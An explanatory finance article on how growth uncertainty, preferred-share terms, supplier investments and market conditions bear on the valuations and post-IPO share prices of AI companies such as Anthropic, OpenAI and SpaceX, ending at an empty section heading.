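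*Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2002) compares two companies that start with $1 million of shareholders' money. One grows 10% a year for certain, and the other grows either 5% or 15% a year, with equal odds. After ten years the first has $2.59 million. The second has either $1.63 million or $4.05 million, an average of $2.84 million, so it is worth about 10% more.

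### The effect of not knowing the growth rate

Suppose a company's sales will grow at a constant rate that nobody knows yet. Investors' estimates of it follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

expected sales after T years ÷ sales today = exp(mT + s²T²/2)

Growth compounds continuously here, so a 30% rate increases sales by about 35% a year. If the mean growth rate m is 30% and the period T is 5 years, a company whose growth rate is certain will multiply its sales by 4.5. The expected factor is 7.4 if the uncertainty s is 20 points, and 5.1 if it is 10 points. If the shares trade at a fixed multiple of expected sales, narrowing the uncertainty from 20 points to 10 lowers their value by 31%, even though mean forecast growth is still 30%.

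Investors should not expect this loss on average, because what they learn about the company will usually change the mean too. The value stays the same if the mean rises by 7.5 points as the uncertainty halves, and the chance of a rise at least that large is about one in three. Otherwise the shares fall, but the gains in the good cases make up for the losses.

The uncertainty has to be about long-run growth. If growth instead varied independently from year to year by 20 points, T² in the formula would become T, and expected sales would be only about 11% higher than with certain growth, not 65%. (The simplified formula in the 2002 paper has T, but a single unknown growth rate calls for T².)

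Pástor and Veronesi tested the idea on American companies from 1963 to 2000. Among those that paid no dividends, the ratio of market value to the accounting value of equity was almost 27% higher for a typical company one year after listing than for an otherwise identical company five years after listing. Over-optimism about new companies could produce the same pattern, but the pattern remained after they controlled for later returns. Learning therefore seems to explain some of young companies' high valuations.

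### Was Nasdaq overpriced in 2000?

The Nasdaq index peaked on March 10, 2000, and had lost 78% by October 2002. Ofek and Richardson argued that internet companies' earnings would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) replied that their argument assumes a known growth rate. If investors require a 20% return, a share priced at 50 times its dividend needs dividend growth of 18% a year. If growth is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, average growth of about 13% is enough to justify the same price.

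At the peak, Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times the accounting value of their equity. Pástor and Veronesi assumed that these companies would earn 3 points a year more on their equity than older companies for about 20 years, and that shares in general would return 3 points a year more than safe bonds. If the size of the profit advantage were certain, Nasdaq would have been worth 4.87 times its accounting value in their model. Uncertainty about the advantage with a standard deviation of 3.38 points was enough to raise that to 8.55. That much uncertainty would make the index move by about 47% a year, close to the 41% to 47% that they measured in 2000.

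The match shows that the peak price was defensible, but it doesn't show that the price was right, because over-excited investors also make prices volatile and the result depends on assumptions that nobody could check at the time. If the profit advantage lasted 15 years instead of 20, it had to be 5 points instead of 3. Amazon and Priceline were the hardest to fit. Even with a 4-point advantage, their prices implied yearly volatility of 147% and 192%, which Pástor and Veronesi considered too high.

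### Waves of IPOs without mispricing

*Rational IPO Waves* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2005) uses similar reasoning to explain why companies list at the same time. In its model, owners wait to list until investors will accept a low return, expect high profits, or are unusually uncertain about new companies. Share prices rise when investors start to accept lower returns, so waves of IPOs should follow high market returns and come before low ones. American data from 1960 to 2002 showed this pattern. The number of IPOs also depended on recent price changes rather than price levels, which Pástor and Veronesi took as evidence against the idea that companies list when shares are overvalued.

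This could explain why the whole market does badly after a wave of IPOs. It does not explain why new shares trail the market, unless they are less risky than other shares, which seems unlikely. It also does not easily explain the average loss of 6% that Baker and Wurgler found in the year after unusually heavy share issuance, because investors who expected that loss would have held safe bonds instead.

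### Booms and falls during a technological revolution

Pástor and Veronesi argued in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that shares in a successful new technology can rise and then fall without anyone being irrational. At first the technology is small, and its failure would hurt only its shareholders, who can spread the risk by owning other things. Once the whole economy depends on it, a disappointment would hurt everybody at once. Investors then demand a higher return for holding the shares, which can lower the price even when news about the technology is good.

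In the model, the uncertainty term that raises the price while the technology is small turns negative and lowers it once adoption is certain. With the degree of risk aversion that Pástor and Veronesi assumed, the term also becomes seven times as large in magnitude. Investors cannot predict the fall because they do not know whether the economy will adopt the technology. As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi noted that Nasdaq shares became twice as sensitive to the overall market between 1997 and 2002. American railroad shares also fell more than others around 1857, when the railroads were spreading west.

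Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that the fall in prices depends on the unrealistic assumption that the economy has a single fixed date on which to adopt the technology or reject it forever. A little good news just before that date can change the decision from rejection to adoption, and the risk jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds gradually and prices rise throughout. Gutierrez and Ready also found that Nasdaq companies' profitability fell along with their share prices after 2000, whereas in the model, prices fall while profits improve.

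This weakens the warning in *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, that a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. The post's argument that even rational prices are likely to fall relies on the 2009 model, in which investors never expect a fall. The uncertainty argument supports a more limited forecast in *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), a column republished by Advisor Perspectives. It predicts that the ratios of AI companies' share prices to their earnings and accounting values will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Those ratios can fall while share prices rise, if the businesses grow fast enough.

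### How much uncertainty Anthropic's price would need

For Anthropic's shares to return 10% a year for three years and then trade at 10 times sales, its revenue would have to grow 37% a year from its third-quarter pace, to about $173 billion. If growth is uncertain, $173 billion only has to be the average of the possible outcomes. The next table applies the formula to several levels of uncertainty. The last column assumes that investors learn about growth steadily over the three years and that nothing else moves the share price.

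| Standard deviation of yearly growth rate | Yearly growth in the middle case | Chance of reaching $173 billion | Implied yearly share volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 37% | Certain | 0% |
| 20 points | 29% | 38% | 35% |
| 30 points | 19% | 33% | 52% |
| 40 points | 7% | 27% | 69% |

With 30 percentage points of uncertainty about growth, Anthropic's price is reasonable even if the middle forecast is only 19% a year. But the company would then have only a one in three chance of reaching the average forecast revenue that justifies the price.

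It is hard to say how uncertain investors should be about growth. The two illustrative paths for Anthropic's revenue ended at about $103 billion and $219 billion. If these were one standard deviation below and above the middle case, the uncertainty about growth would be about 13 percentage points and would add only 7% to expected revenue. The true range is probably wider, because both paths assume that growth fades smoothly.

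Recent work on AI spending also suggests a wide range of possible outcomes. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) describes research by the finance professor Jessica Wachter on the $1 trillion that large technology companies have committed to AI. The companies are in effect betting that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years, and they risk bankruptcy if it doesn't. In *bubbel trubbel* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman called himself "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI is a bubble. The economist Jared Bernstein thought it probably was, but still expected AI to raise productivity significantly.

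Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026) argue in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds* that a wider range of possible futures makes AI shares worth more, as it does for an option. Whether a wider range raises their value also depends on what investors are uncertain about.

### When uncertainty does not raise value

The formula starts from an average growth rate. If an analyst forecasts revenue in dollars by averaging over good and bad cases, the forecast already includes the effect of uncertainty, and adding a premium would count that effect twice. A risk of failure can also lower the average. A 20% chance of bankruptcy reduces the expected value by 20% unless the other outcomes improve.

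Uncertainty about profit margins doesn't raise a company's value if the average margin stays the same and doesn't depend on growth. If the company grows quickly by cutting prices, its value is lower. Suppose its sales over five years are equally likely to multiply by 12.2 or 1.65. With a 25% margin in both cases, its expected profit is 1.73 times today's sales. With a 15% margin in the fast case and 35% in the slow one, the average margin is still 25%, but expected profit is 30% lower, at 1.20 times today's sales. Developers that have to keep buying more compute to serve more customers could face this problem.

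Uncertainty about which developer will win does not make the developers worth more as a group. If three companies compete for a market worth $3 trillion, their expected shares of it add up to $3 trillion no matter how unsure investors are about the winner. Only uncertainty about the size of the market can raise the total, so valuing each company as if it had a good chance of dominating would overvalue the group.

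Pástor and Veronesi also assume that a company finances its own growth. A developer with large compute commitments may have to sell shares after bad news, when the price is low. Selling then dilutes the existing owners and makes bad outcomes worse for them.

Discount rates matter just as much. In the example with 20 points of uncertainty over five years, the uncertainty is worth 10 extra points of growth a year, so a discount rate 10 points higher would cancel it. The 2002 model assumes that the uncertainty concerns one company and can be diversified away, so the uncertainty doesn't raise the discount rate. Pástor and Veronesi noted in 2005 that uncertainty about profits in the whole economy also raises the discount rate, so its net effect on prices is fairly small. Much of the uncertainty about AI now seems to be economy-wide.

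Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives a reason the discount rate might instead be low. In his model, investors buy AI shares as insurance against extremely rapid AI progress that would reduce what they can consume, for example by taking their jobs. People will pay a high price for insurance even though they expect a low return on it. If many people buy AI shares for this reason, low average returns would not prove that the buyers were too optimistic.

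### What would tell uncertainty from sentiment

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that a price above an analyst's estimate of value can mean that investors are mistaken or that the estimate leaves out a chance of growth. Explanations based on uncertainty and on sentiment differ in detail, but both predict high volatility, more losers than winners, waves of listings, and price-to-sales ratios that fall as a company ages.

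| Evidence | If uncertainty explains the price | If sentiment explains the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average return over several years | About the same as on equally risky shares | Lower |
| Price reaction to company results | Gains and losses balance out on average | Losses on average, as results let optimists down |
| End of a lock-up | No change on average | A fall, by Miller's argument |
| Shares that are costly to sell short | Same returns as others, apart from lending fees | Worse returns than others |

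For IPOs in general, the evidence on short selling and lock-ups favors sentiment as the explanation for high prices, at least for the companies that investors disagree about most. Data on AI companies cannot yet settle the question. Gutierrez and Ready followed companies held by five AI funds from October 2022 to December 2025 and found that profitability and share prices rose together. Investors were therefore responding at least partly to real improvements, but they may have overreacted to them. Most of these companies were already established, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic or SpaceX.

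Statistical tests of prices alone do little to show whether uncertainty about growth justifies a high price. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) looks for periods of explosive price growth in AI-related shares, but notes that major innovations both make long-run profits more uncertain and encourage investors to value companies on stories. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* reports that by October 2026 share prices had become more moderate relative to forecast earnings but were still high on longer-term measures. Multiples would fall as investors learned more about future profits, but overly optimistic forecasts would also make shares look cheaper.

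It will take a very long time to tell from returns whether a high price was justified. If a share has 60% annual volatility unrelated to the market and trails the market by an average of 10% a year, the shortfall would take about 144 years to reach two standard errors. Including other AI companies would shorten the wait only a little, because their shares tend to move together.

Commercial success for AI would not settle whether investors had paid too much. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows that temporary optimism can fund AI capacity that remains useful after share prices correct. The economy could then gain from AI even though the investors who funded it overpaid.

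Options could give a quicker test of the uncertainty argument, because the price of a long-dated option depends on how much investors expect the share to move. If the prices of Anthropic's options implied volatility of only 35% a year, investors could not be as uncertain as the last two rows of the Anthropic table require, and justifying its share price would require either faster expected growth or a lower discount rate. Higher volatility would be consistent with the argument but would not confirm it, because sentiment also moves prices.

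## How private funding rounds set a headline value

OpenAI has no daily share price. The value cited in news reports is its post-money valuation, which applies the price of the newest shares to every share. This is less reliable than a listed company's market value. Usually one lead investor negotiates the price, and the others accept it or stay out. People who think the price is too high can't bet against it, because there are no shares to borrow and no listed options. The new shares also often carry rights that the older ones lack, so their price overstates what the older ones are worth.

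### What the new shares include

Investors in private rounds usually receive preferred shares. If another company buys the business, they can convert these into ordinary shares or claim a fixed sum before the ordinary shareholders get anything. This sum, called the liquidation preference, most often equals what the investors paid.

Suppose a company has 900 million ordinary shares and sells 100 million preferred shares at $1 each, for a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Somebody will later buy the company for either $1.5 billion or $50 million, with equal odds. At the high price, the new investors convert to ordinary shares and receive a tenth, or $150 million. At the low price, they use their right to be repaid first and take the whole $50 million. They get $100 million on average, which is what they paid. The ordinary shareholders get $1.35 billion or nothing, an average of 75 cents a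 share. The company is therefore worth $775 million, and its headline value is 29% too high even though the new investors paid a fair price.

An IPO guarantee gives investors extra shares if the offer price is below an agreed level. In October 2014 the payments company Square sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46, which gave it a post-money valuation of $6 billion. It promised the buyers at least $18.56 of ordinary shares for each preferred share if it went public. Square went public a year later at $9 a share, so each preferred share became about 2.06 ordinary shares (18.56/9). The buyers made 20%, even though the offer price was 42% below what they had paid. Their extra shares were worth $93 million and came at the other owners' expense (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017, *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*).

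Employees are the most likely to be misled. Around the time of that round, Square gave staff options to buy ordinary shares at $9.11. Subtracting $9.11 from the latest price suggests each option was worth about $6.34, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimated $2.85.

### The values of 135 private companies

Gornall and Strebulaev collected the legal filings that set out shareholders' rights at 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. For each one, they calculated the company value at which the newest shares, with all their rights, were worth what investors had paid. This is the calculation from the example above, with a full range of outcomes instead of two. They assumed that company values move by about 90% a year and that investors wait four years on average for a sale or IPO.

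In the final version of the paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found that reported valuations were 48% above fair value on average. The price of the newest shares was 56% above the value of an ordinary share, and 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. The table shows how much particular terms matter, using the 2017 draft's example of a company with a $1 billion post-money valuation. The round raises $100 million unless the table gives another amount.

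| Terms of the new shares | Headline value above fair value |
| --- | --- |
| Money back first in a sale, conversion in an IPO | 30% |
| Same, with priority over earlier investors | 36% |
| Same, with money back guaranteed in an IPO | 56% |
| Same, with a 25% return guaranteed in an IPO | 75% |
| Same, with twice the money back in a sale | 94% |
| Standard terms, but a $10 million round | 44% |
| Standard terms, but a $400 million round | 14% |

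A company can report a higher valuation even as its fair value falls. SpaceX sold shares in August 2008, after failed launches and during the financial crisis, and promised the buyers twice their money back if the company was sold. Its post-money valuation rose 36% from the previous round, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since it may just have had trouble raising money.

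The draft's estimate that the median company was 37% overvalued holds up fairly well under other assumptions. It fell to 27% if investors never blocked an IPO that would hurt them, and to 28% if there was a one in four chance that they lost their special rights. The model corrects only for contract terms and assumes the new investors paid a fair price. If those investors were too optimistic, the companies were worth even less.

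The 48% average overvaluation in Gornall and Strebulaev's study probably overstates the problem for OpenAI, which is far larger than most of the companies they examined. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is much more likely to go public than to be bought, and preferred shares normally convert to common stock in an IPO, so a liquidation preference is worth little. Uber, whose newest investors had few special rights, was only 12% overvalued, but Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that a right to block a low-priced IPO would have raised that to 52%. For OpenAI, the terms to look for are IPO guarantees and vetoes, which companies rarely announce.

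### Hot markets without an exchange

Private prices can rise because funds have more money to invest. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, found that venture funds paid higher prices for new investments when more money flowed into them. Better prospects for startups could explain this by both attracting money and raising prices. To rule that out, they used the money flowing into buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Those flows reflect investors' general appetite for private investments and should have little to do with startups' prospects. The part of venture funding that moved with buyout flows still raised prices. The effect was largest in the states with the most venture investment, and the higher prices did not seem related to how well the companies later did.

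Returns after such periods also resemble those after hot IPO markets. David Robinson and Berk Sensoy found that heavy fundraising by private equity funds, including venture funds, preceded low cash payouts from the funds and low stock market returns. Like Baker and Wurgler's results on share issues, this could mean that investors put in the most money when prices are too high, or simply when they are willing to accept lower returns.

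Hot markets also change which companies get funded. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) found that startups first funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more on the day of their IPO, and had more patents, than companies first funded in quieter times. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful money leads venture capitalists, especially the most experienced ones, to back riskier and more original ideas. Helwege and Liang found much less difference between companies that went public in hot and cold markets, perhaps because many of the failures never reached an IPO.

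Anthropic raised its first round in 2021, a hot year, and its success is the kind these results predict. But that success is weak evidence about whether its later investors paid too much. Gompers and Lerner's result is more relevant to the latest rounds, since investors with a great deal of money have been competing for shares in a few AI developers. Most of that money, however, came from technology companies, state-backed funds and other large investors, whereas Gompers and Lerner studied venture funds.

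### Trading before a listing

Some private shares change hands between rounds through employee share sales, in which a company lets staff sell some of their shares to approved investors. OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Such a sale is closer to a funding round than to a market, because the company usually chooses the buyers and limits how much each employee can sell.

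Investors without that access can sometimes buy into a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold shares in one business. The buyer owns part of the vehicle, pays its fees and may not know exactly what it holds. Gornall and Strebulaev describe a vehicle that offered ordinary shares in Wish, an online shop, at 20.6% below the price of the latest round. But the latest investors had bought preferred shares, so if another company had bought Wish for $750 million, the latest investors would have got their money back and the vehicle's investors would have received nothing.

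A few exchange-listed funds, open to any investor, hold private shares. A closed-end fund has a fixed number of shares, so its price can move far from the value of what it owns. In April 2024 Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund whose largest holding was SpaceX, briefly traded at around twenty times its last reported assets per share. The fund was tiny and optimists had almost no other way to buy SpaceX, so this is an extreme case of Miller's argument about scarce shares. The price shows that some people were desperate to own SpaceX, but it is hardly evidence of what the whole company was worth.

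Private shares trade too rarely to update a private company's value every day. Mutual funds usually value their holdings at the price of the latest round, even when they own an older class of shares with weaker rights. Companies typically create a new class of shares every one or two years, so that price can be more than a year old. A company with enough cash can also keep the old price by not raising money in a bad market. If it does raise money, it can offer new investors better terms instead of a lower price, as SpaceX did in 2008.

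### The latest rounds at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table lists the two companies' recent rounds and OpenAI's employee sale. The last column divides the amount by the valuation.

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Fraction of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
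| OpenAI (employee sale) | October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| OpenAI (first part of a round) | November 2026 | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.9% |

Anthropic's valuation rose about two and a half times between February and May 2026, but its revenue grew even faster. February's valuation was about 42 times January's annualized revenue, while May's was about 21 times that month's. Investors therefore paid about half as much for each dollar of annualized revenue in May as in February.

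Anthropic's offer price in November was a good test of its May valuation. The company's value at that price was 39% higher than in May, but this included about $118 billion from the November share sales. Without that money, the existing company was worth roughly $1.23 trillion, or 27% more than in May. If May's valuation also counted shares reserved for future awards, as private valuations often do, it is better to use the count of 18.0 billion shares, which gives a rise of about 43%. Either way, the May investors had a gain at the offer price and a larger one at the first close, so a simple money-back guarantee would have paid them nothing.

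In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in its latest round at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to EconoTimes. By late October, it had lowered the target valuation to $1.25 trillion. The investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round, which sources described as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A week later, some investors cut their commitments as AI shares fell, and OpenAI lowered the amount to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

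OpenAI secured about $11 billion in early November (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). By December 1 it had not found the rest of the $20 billion round and had given investors more time. One financial adviser said that none of his wealthy clients wanted to take part and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

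Reports disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) gives it as a post-money valuation, while AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) calls it the value before the investment. The difference is at most $20 billion, or 1.6%. Either way, the share price was about 45% higher than in March, assuming OpenAI had not issued many shares in between. The valuation was also well above the $1 trillion that Altman had reportedly wanted from an IPO in June.

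Nobody had paid the $1.4 trillion price, so the drop to $1.25 trillion is not a loss for anyone. The unfilled round is worse news, because the missing $9 billion suggests that the next buyer would want a lower price or better terms. On an exchange, the price falls until buyers take all the shares on offer. In a private round, the company sets the price and raises less than it sought if demand is weak. The valuation has stayed at $1.25 trillion since October, so it is a poor guide to what investors thought in December. A large IPO could still find enough optimistic buyers at that price, since it would reach many more people.

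OpenAI's $11 billion round is also small, at under 1% of the headline value. In Gornall and Strebulaev's example, a round that raises 1% of the headline value can overstate the company's value by much more than one that raises 10%. OpenAI's price would therefore be especially unreliable if the new shares came with strong protections.

### When suppliers are also shareholders

Much of the money in these rounds comes from companies that sell compute to the developers. In *Scaling AI for everyone*, OpenAI (2026) announced $110 billion of investment on February 27, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. It announced supply deals with Amazon and Nvidia at the same time. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

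Such deals don't by themselves inflate the developer's valuation, though critics call them circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. If a chip maker pays the same price for shares as everyone else, and the developer buys chips it would have bought anyway at the usual price, the result is the same as if the developer had raised the money from a pension fund. The deal also doesn't increase the developer's revenue unless the supplier becomes a large customer too.

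A supplier's investment inflates the valuation if the supplier gains something besides the shares. Suppose a chip maker keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. It pays $10 billion for 2% of a developer, on condition that the developer buys an extra $10 billion of chips. The price implies a valuation of $500 billion. But the chip maker earns $6 billion on the chips, so it breaks even if its shares are worth only $4 billion, which would value the developer at $200 billion.

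This only works if the order adds to the supplier's profit. When chips are scarce, the chip maker could have sold them to another customer for the same profit, so it has no reason to overpay for the shares. A supplier trying to win a customer from a rival has more reason to. Any compute spending that OpenAI moved to Amazon from another cloud company would be new business for Amazon, even if OpenAI's total spending stayed the same.

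The headline value can also overstate what investors paid if they didn't pay in cash. If a supplier buys shares with $10 billion of computing credits at list price, and the developer could have bought the same capacity for $8 billion, the true price of the shares is 20% lower than the headline price. The developer can also agree to pay above the market rate for compute in return for a higher share price. The extra cost then appears in its future accounts, where later investors may not connect it with the round.

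The best check on a headline valuation is whether investors who sell nothing to the company paid the same price on the same terms. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell to OpenAI, supplied nearly three-quarters of the $110 billion it announced in February. The rest came from SoftBank, which already owned a large stake and could report a higher value for it if the new price was high. Other investors later brought the round to $122 billion. They seem to have paid the same price, because the final valuation of $852 billion equals the original $730 billion plus the $122 billion raised. Their $12 billion is better evidence of OpenAI's value in March than the other $110 billion, though it bought less than 2% of the company.

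Anthropic's seven business partners had less influence on its IPO price. They paid the same $83 a share as the public, and the banks had set that price using orders from many investors who sell Anthropic nothing. The partners may have raised the price a little by buying 313 million shares that Anthropic would otherwise have had to sell to others, probably for slightly less. Since November 19, people who disagree with the price have been able to trade on that opinion.

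## How AI companies have traded since listing

Anthropic's shares closed at about $126 on December 4, 2026, 52% above their offer price and 30% above their first-day close. SpaceX's closed at about $132, 2% below their offer price and roughly 16% below their first-day close. The table compares these returns with those of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It also includes CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, over its first nine months as a listed company.

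| Company | Offer price | First close | Later close | Market-adjusted return from offer (points) | Market-adjusted return from first close (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave (March 2025) | $40 | $40 | $72 (December 31, 2025) | +56 | +56 |
| SpaceX (June 2026) | $135 | about $158 | about $132 (December 4, 2026) | −7 to +8 | −22 to −6 |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | $83 | $97.17 | about $126 (December 4, 2026) | +47 to +52 | +25 to +30 |

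Anthropic's latest price is its December 3 close of $121.04, from International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (2026), plus the next day's gain of just over 4%, from APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026). SpaceX's latest price is calculated from the percentage changes in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026), and its first close is calculated from its market value of $2.1 trillion that day.

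The ranges reflect uncertainty about the S&P 500's level on each listing date. The index closed near 6,955 on November 20 and at 7,297 on December 4. It was slightly higher when Anthropic listed than on November 20, so it has risen by at most 5% since then. In June it was between its November low and its October peak, so it has changed by between roughly −10% and +5% since SpaceX listed. SpaceX has therefore trailed the market from its first close, but the range is too wide to show whether it has done so from its offer price.

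Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of AI models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu closed its first day 13% above its offer price, and MiniMax closed 109% above. The chipmaker Cerebras went public at $185 a share. On November 11 its shares were about 45% below that price and 74% below their first-day high, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026).

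### How two buyers of one share get opposite results

According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic's $83 IPO*, an investor holding 100 Anthropic shares received at the offer price was up $591 at the close on November 20, while one holding 100 shares bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down $2,259.

The two returns are linked by the first-day return:

1 + return from offer = (1 + first-day return) × (1 + return since first close)

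Anthropic's shares were offered at $83 and closed their first day at $97.17, a 17% return. At any price in between, a buyer at the offer price had a gain and a buyer at the first close had a loss. This range is wider when the first-day return is larger. Anthropic's shares could have fallen 14.6% from their first close before a buyer at the offer price lost money, while MiniMax's could have fallen 52%.

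| Anthropic buyer | Price paid | November 20 ($88.91) | November 24 ($81.91) | December 4 (about $126) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the offer price | $83.00 | +7% | −1% | +52% |
| At the first close | $97.17 | −9% | −16% | +30% |
| At the opening price | $111.50 | −20% | −27% | +13% |

All three buyers had losses on November 24 and gains ten days later, so a headline about an IPO's performance can depend on both the starting price and the week.

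### The autumn fall in AI shares

The S&P 500 began falling well before Anthropic's shares started trading. It peaked on October 6, and by November 20, its seventh losing day in a row, it had fallen more than 10%, which investors call a correction. The Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted heavily toward technology companies, was already in a correction and lost another 1,261 points that day, according to Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*. The drop of about 5% erased its gains for the year.

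Chipmakers fell much further than the index. Nvidia was 29% below its October peak by November 11, and on November 20 it lost another 14% amid reports of an American accounting probe. AMD fell 13% the same day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), Nvidia jumped nearly 30% on November 23 after it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the S&P 500 rose about 4%. News about Nvidia, one very large supplier, therefore caused part of what looked like a general fall and recovery in AI shares.

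Interest rates were a more general cause. The yield on ten-year American government bonds was about 5% in early December, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate within days. Higher rates reduce the value of companies most when their profits lie far in the future. If the return that investors require rises from 10% to 11%, the value today of a profit expected in 15 years falls by 13%, compared with 2% for a profit expected in two years.

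Doubts about AI itself also played a part, most clearly on December 4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as in September and nearly 20% below an internal target. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Yet more shares in the index were rising than falling an hour before the close, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), and bond yields had dropped after a weak jobs report. CoreWeave was down 12% at that point. In Tokyo, SoftBank went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss.

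The S&P 500 was still more than 5% below its October peak after that day's trading.

### Anthropic's first eleven trading days

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, touched $115.10 and closed at $97.17. They fell to $88.91 the next day and missed the rally of November 23. On November 24, three brokers began covering the company with positive ratings and price targets of up to $150, but the shares closed at $81.91, below the offer price. They fell as low as $73.85 that week, 36% below their first-day high, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They then rose 11% on November 27 and 16% on November 30, and set a record on December 4.

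Subtracting the change in the Nasdaq indexes gives a rough idea of how much of each change was specific to Anthropic. The rows use the Nasdaq Composite, except the one for November 23. That row uses the Nasdaq-100, which covers 100 of the exchange's largest companies.

| Date | Anthropic | Nasdaq | Difference (points) | News that day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 20 | −8.5% | about −5% | −3 | Reported accounting probe at Nvidia |
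| November 23 | about −1.5% | about +6% | −8 | Nvidia reinstated Huang |
| November 27 | +11.0% | +2.3% | +9 | First trading day after Thanksgiving |
| November 30 | +15.9% | +1.5% | +14 | An index provider added Anthropic |
| December 4 | about +4% | −2.4% | +6 | OpenAI's reported revenue shortfall |

More than half of Anthropic's loss on November 20 matched the general market decline that day. Between the closes of November 23 and December 4, Anthropic gained about 44% while the Nasdaq-100 hardly changed.

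Index funds may explain some of that gain. MSCI, whose indexes many funds track, added Anthropic at the close on November 30. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares, or about 340 million, by the end of the year. That is roughly three days of trading at the pace of December 3, and slightly more than insiders may start selling on December 15. Late on December 3, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21 under the fast-track rules that had already admitted SpaceX, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). But in earlier studies, shares that joined the S&P 500 gained only about 3%, so these purchases probably account for a small part of the rise.

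Anthropic also published new results on the mathematics behind some encryption on November 30, and around the same time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward a proposal for federal AI policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) cautions that the timing of the proposal does not show that it caused the rise in Anthropic's shares.

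OpenAI's weak sales are a more convincing reason, at least for December 4. International Business Times attributes them partly to a disappointing reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Weak sales hurt the companies that sell chips and data centers to OpenAI, but they could help a rival if customers are switching. Investors seem to have seen it that way, since they sold the suppliers and bought Anthropic. AI shares usually rise and fall together.

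Anthropic's seven co-founders sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the IPO, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). Other existing shareholders sold very little. At the December 4 price, the founders' shares were worth about $1 billion more than they sold for. If the founders sold because they thought the $83 IPO price was too high, and not just to spread their risk, buyers have so far disagreed.

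At $126 a share on December 4, Anthropic's basic market value was about $1.69 trillion, or 48 times its revenue in the year to September. That multiple was up from 37 at the first close and well inside the range where earlier large IPOs performed worst.

### SpaceX since June

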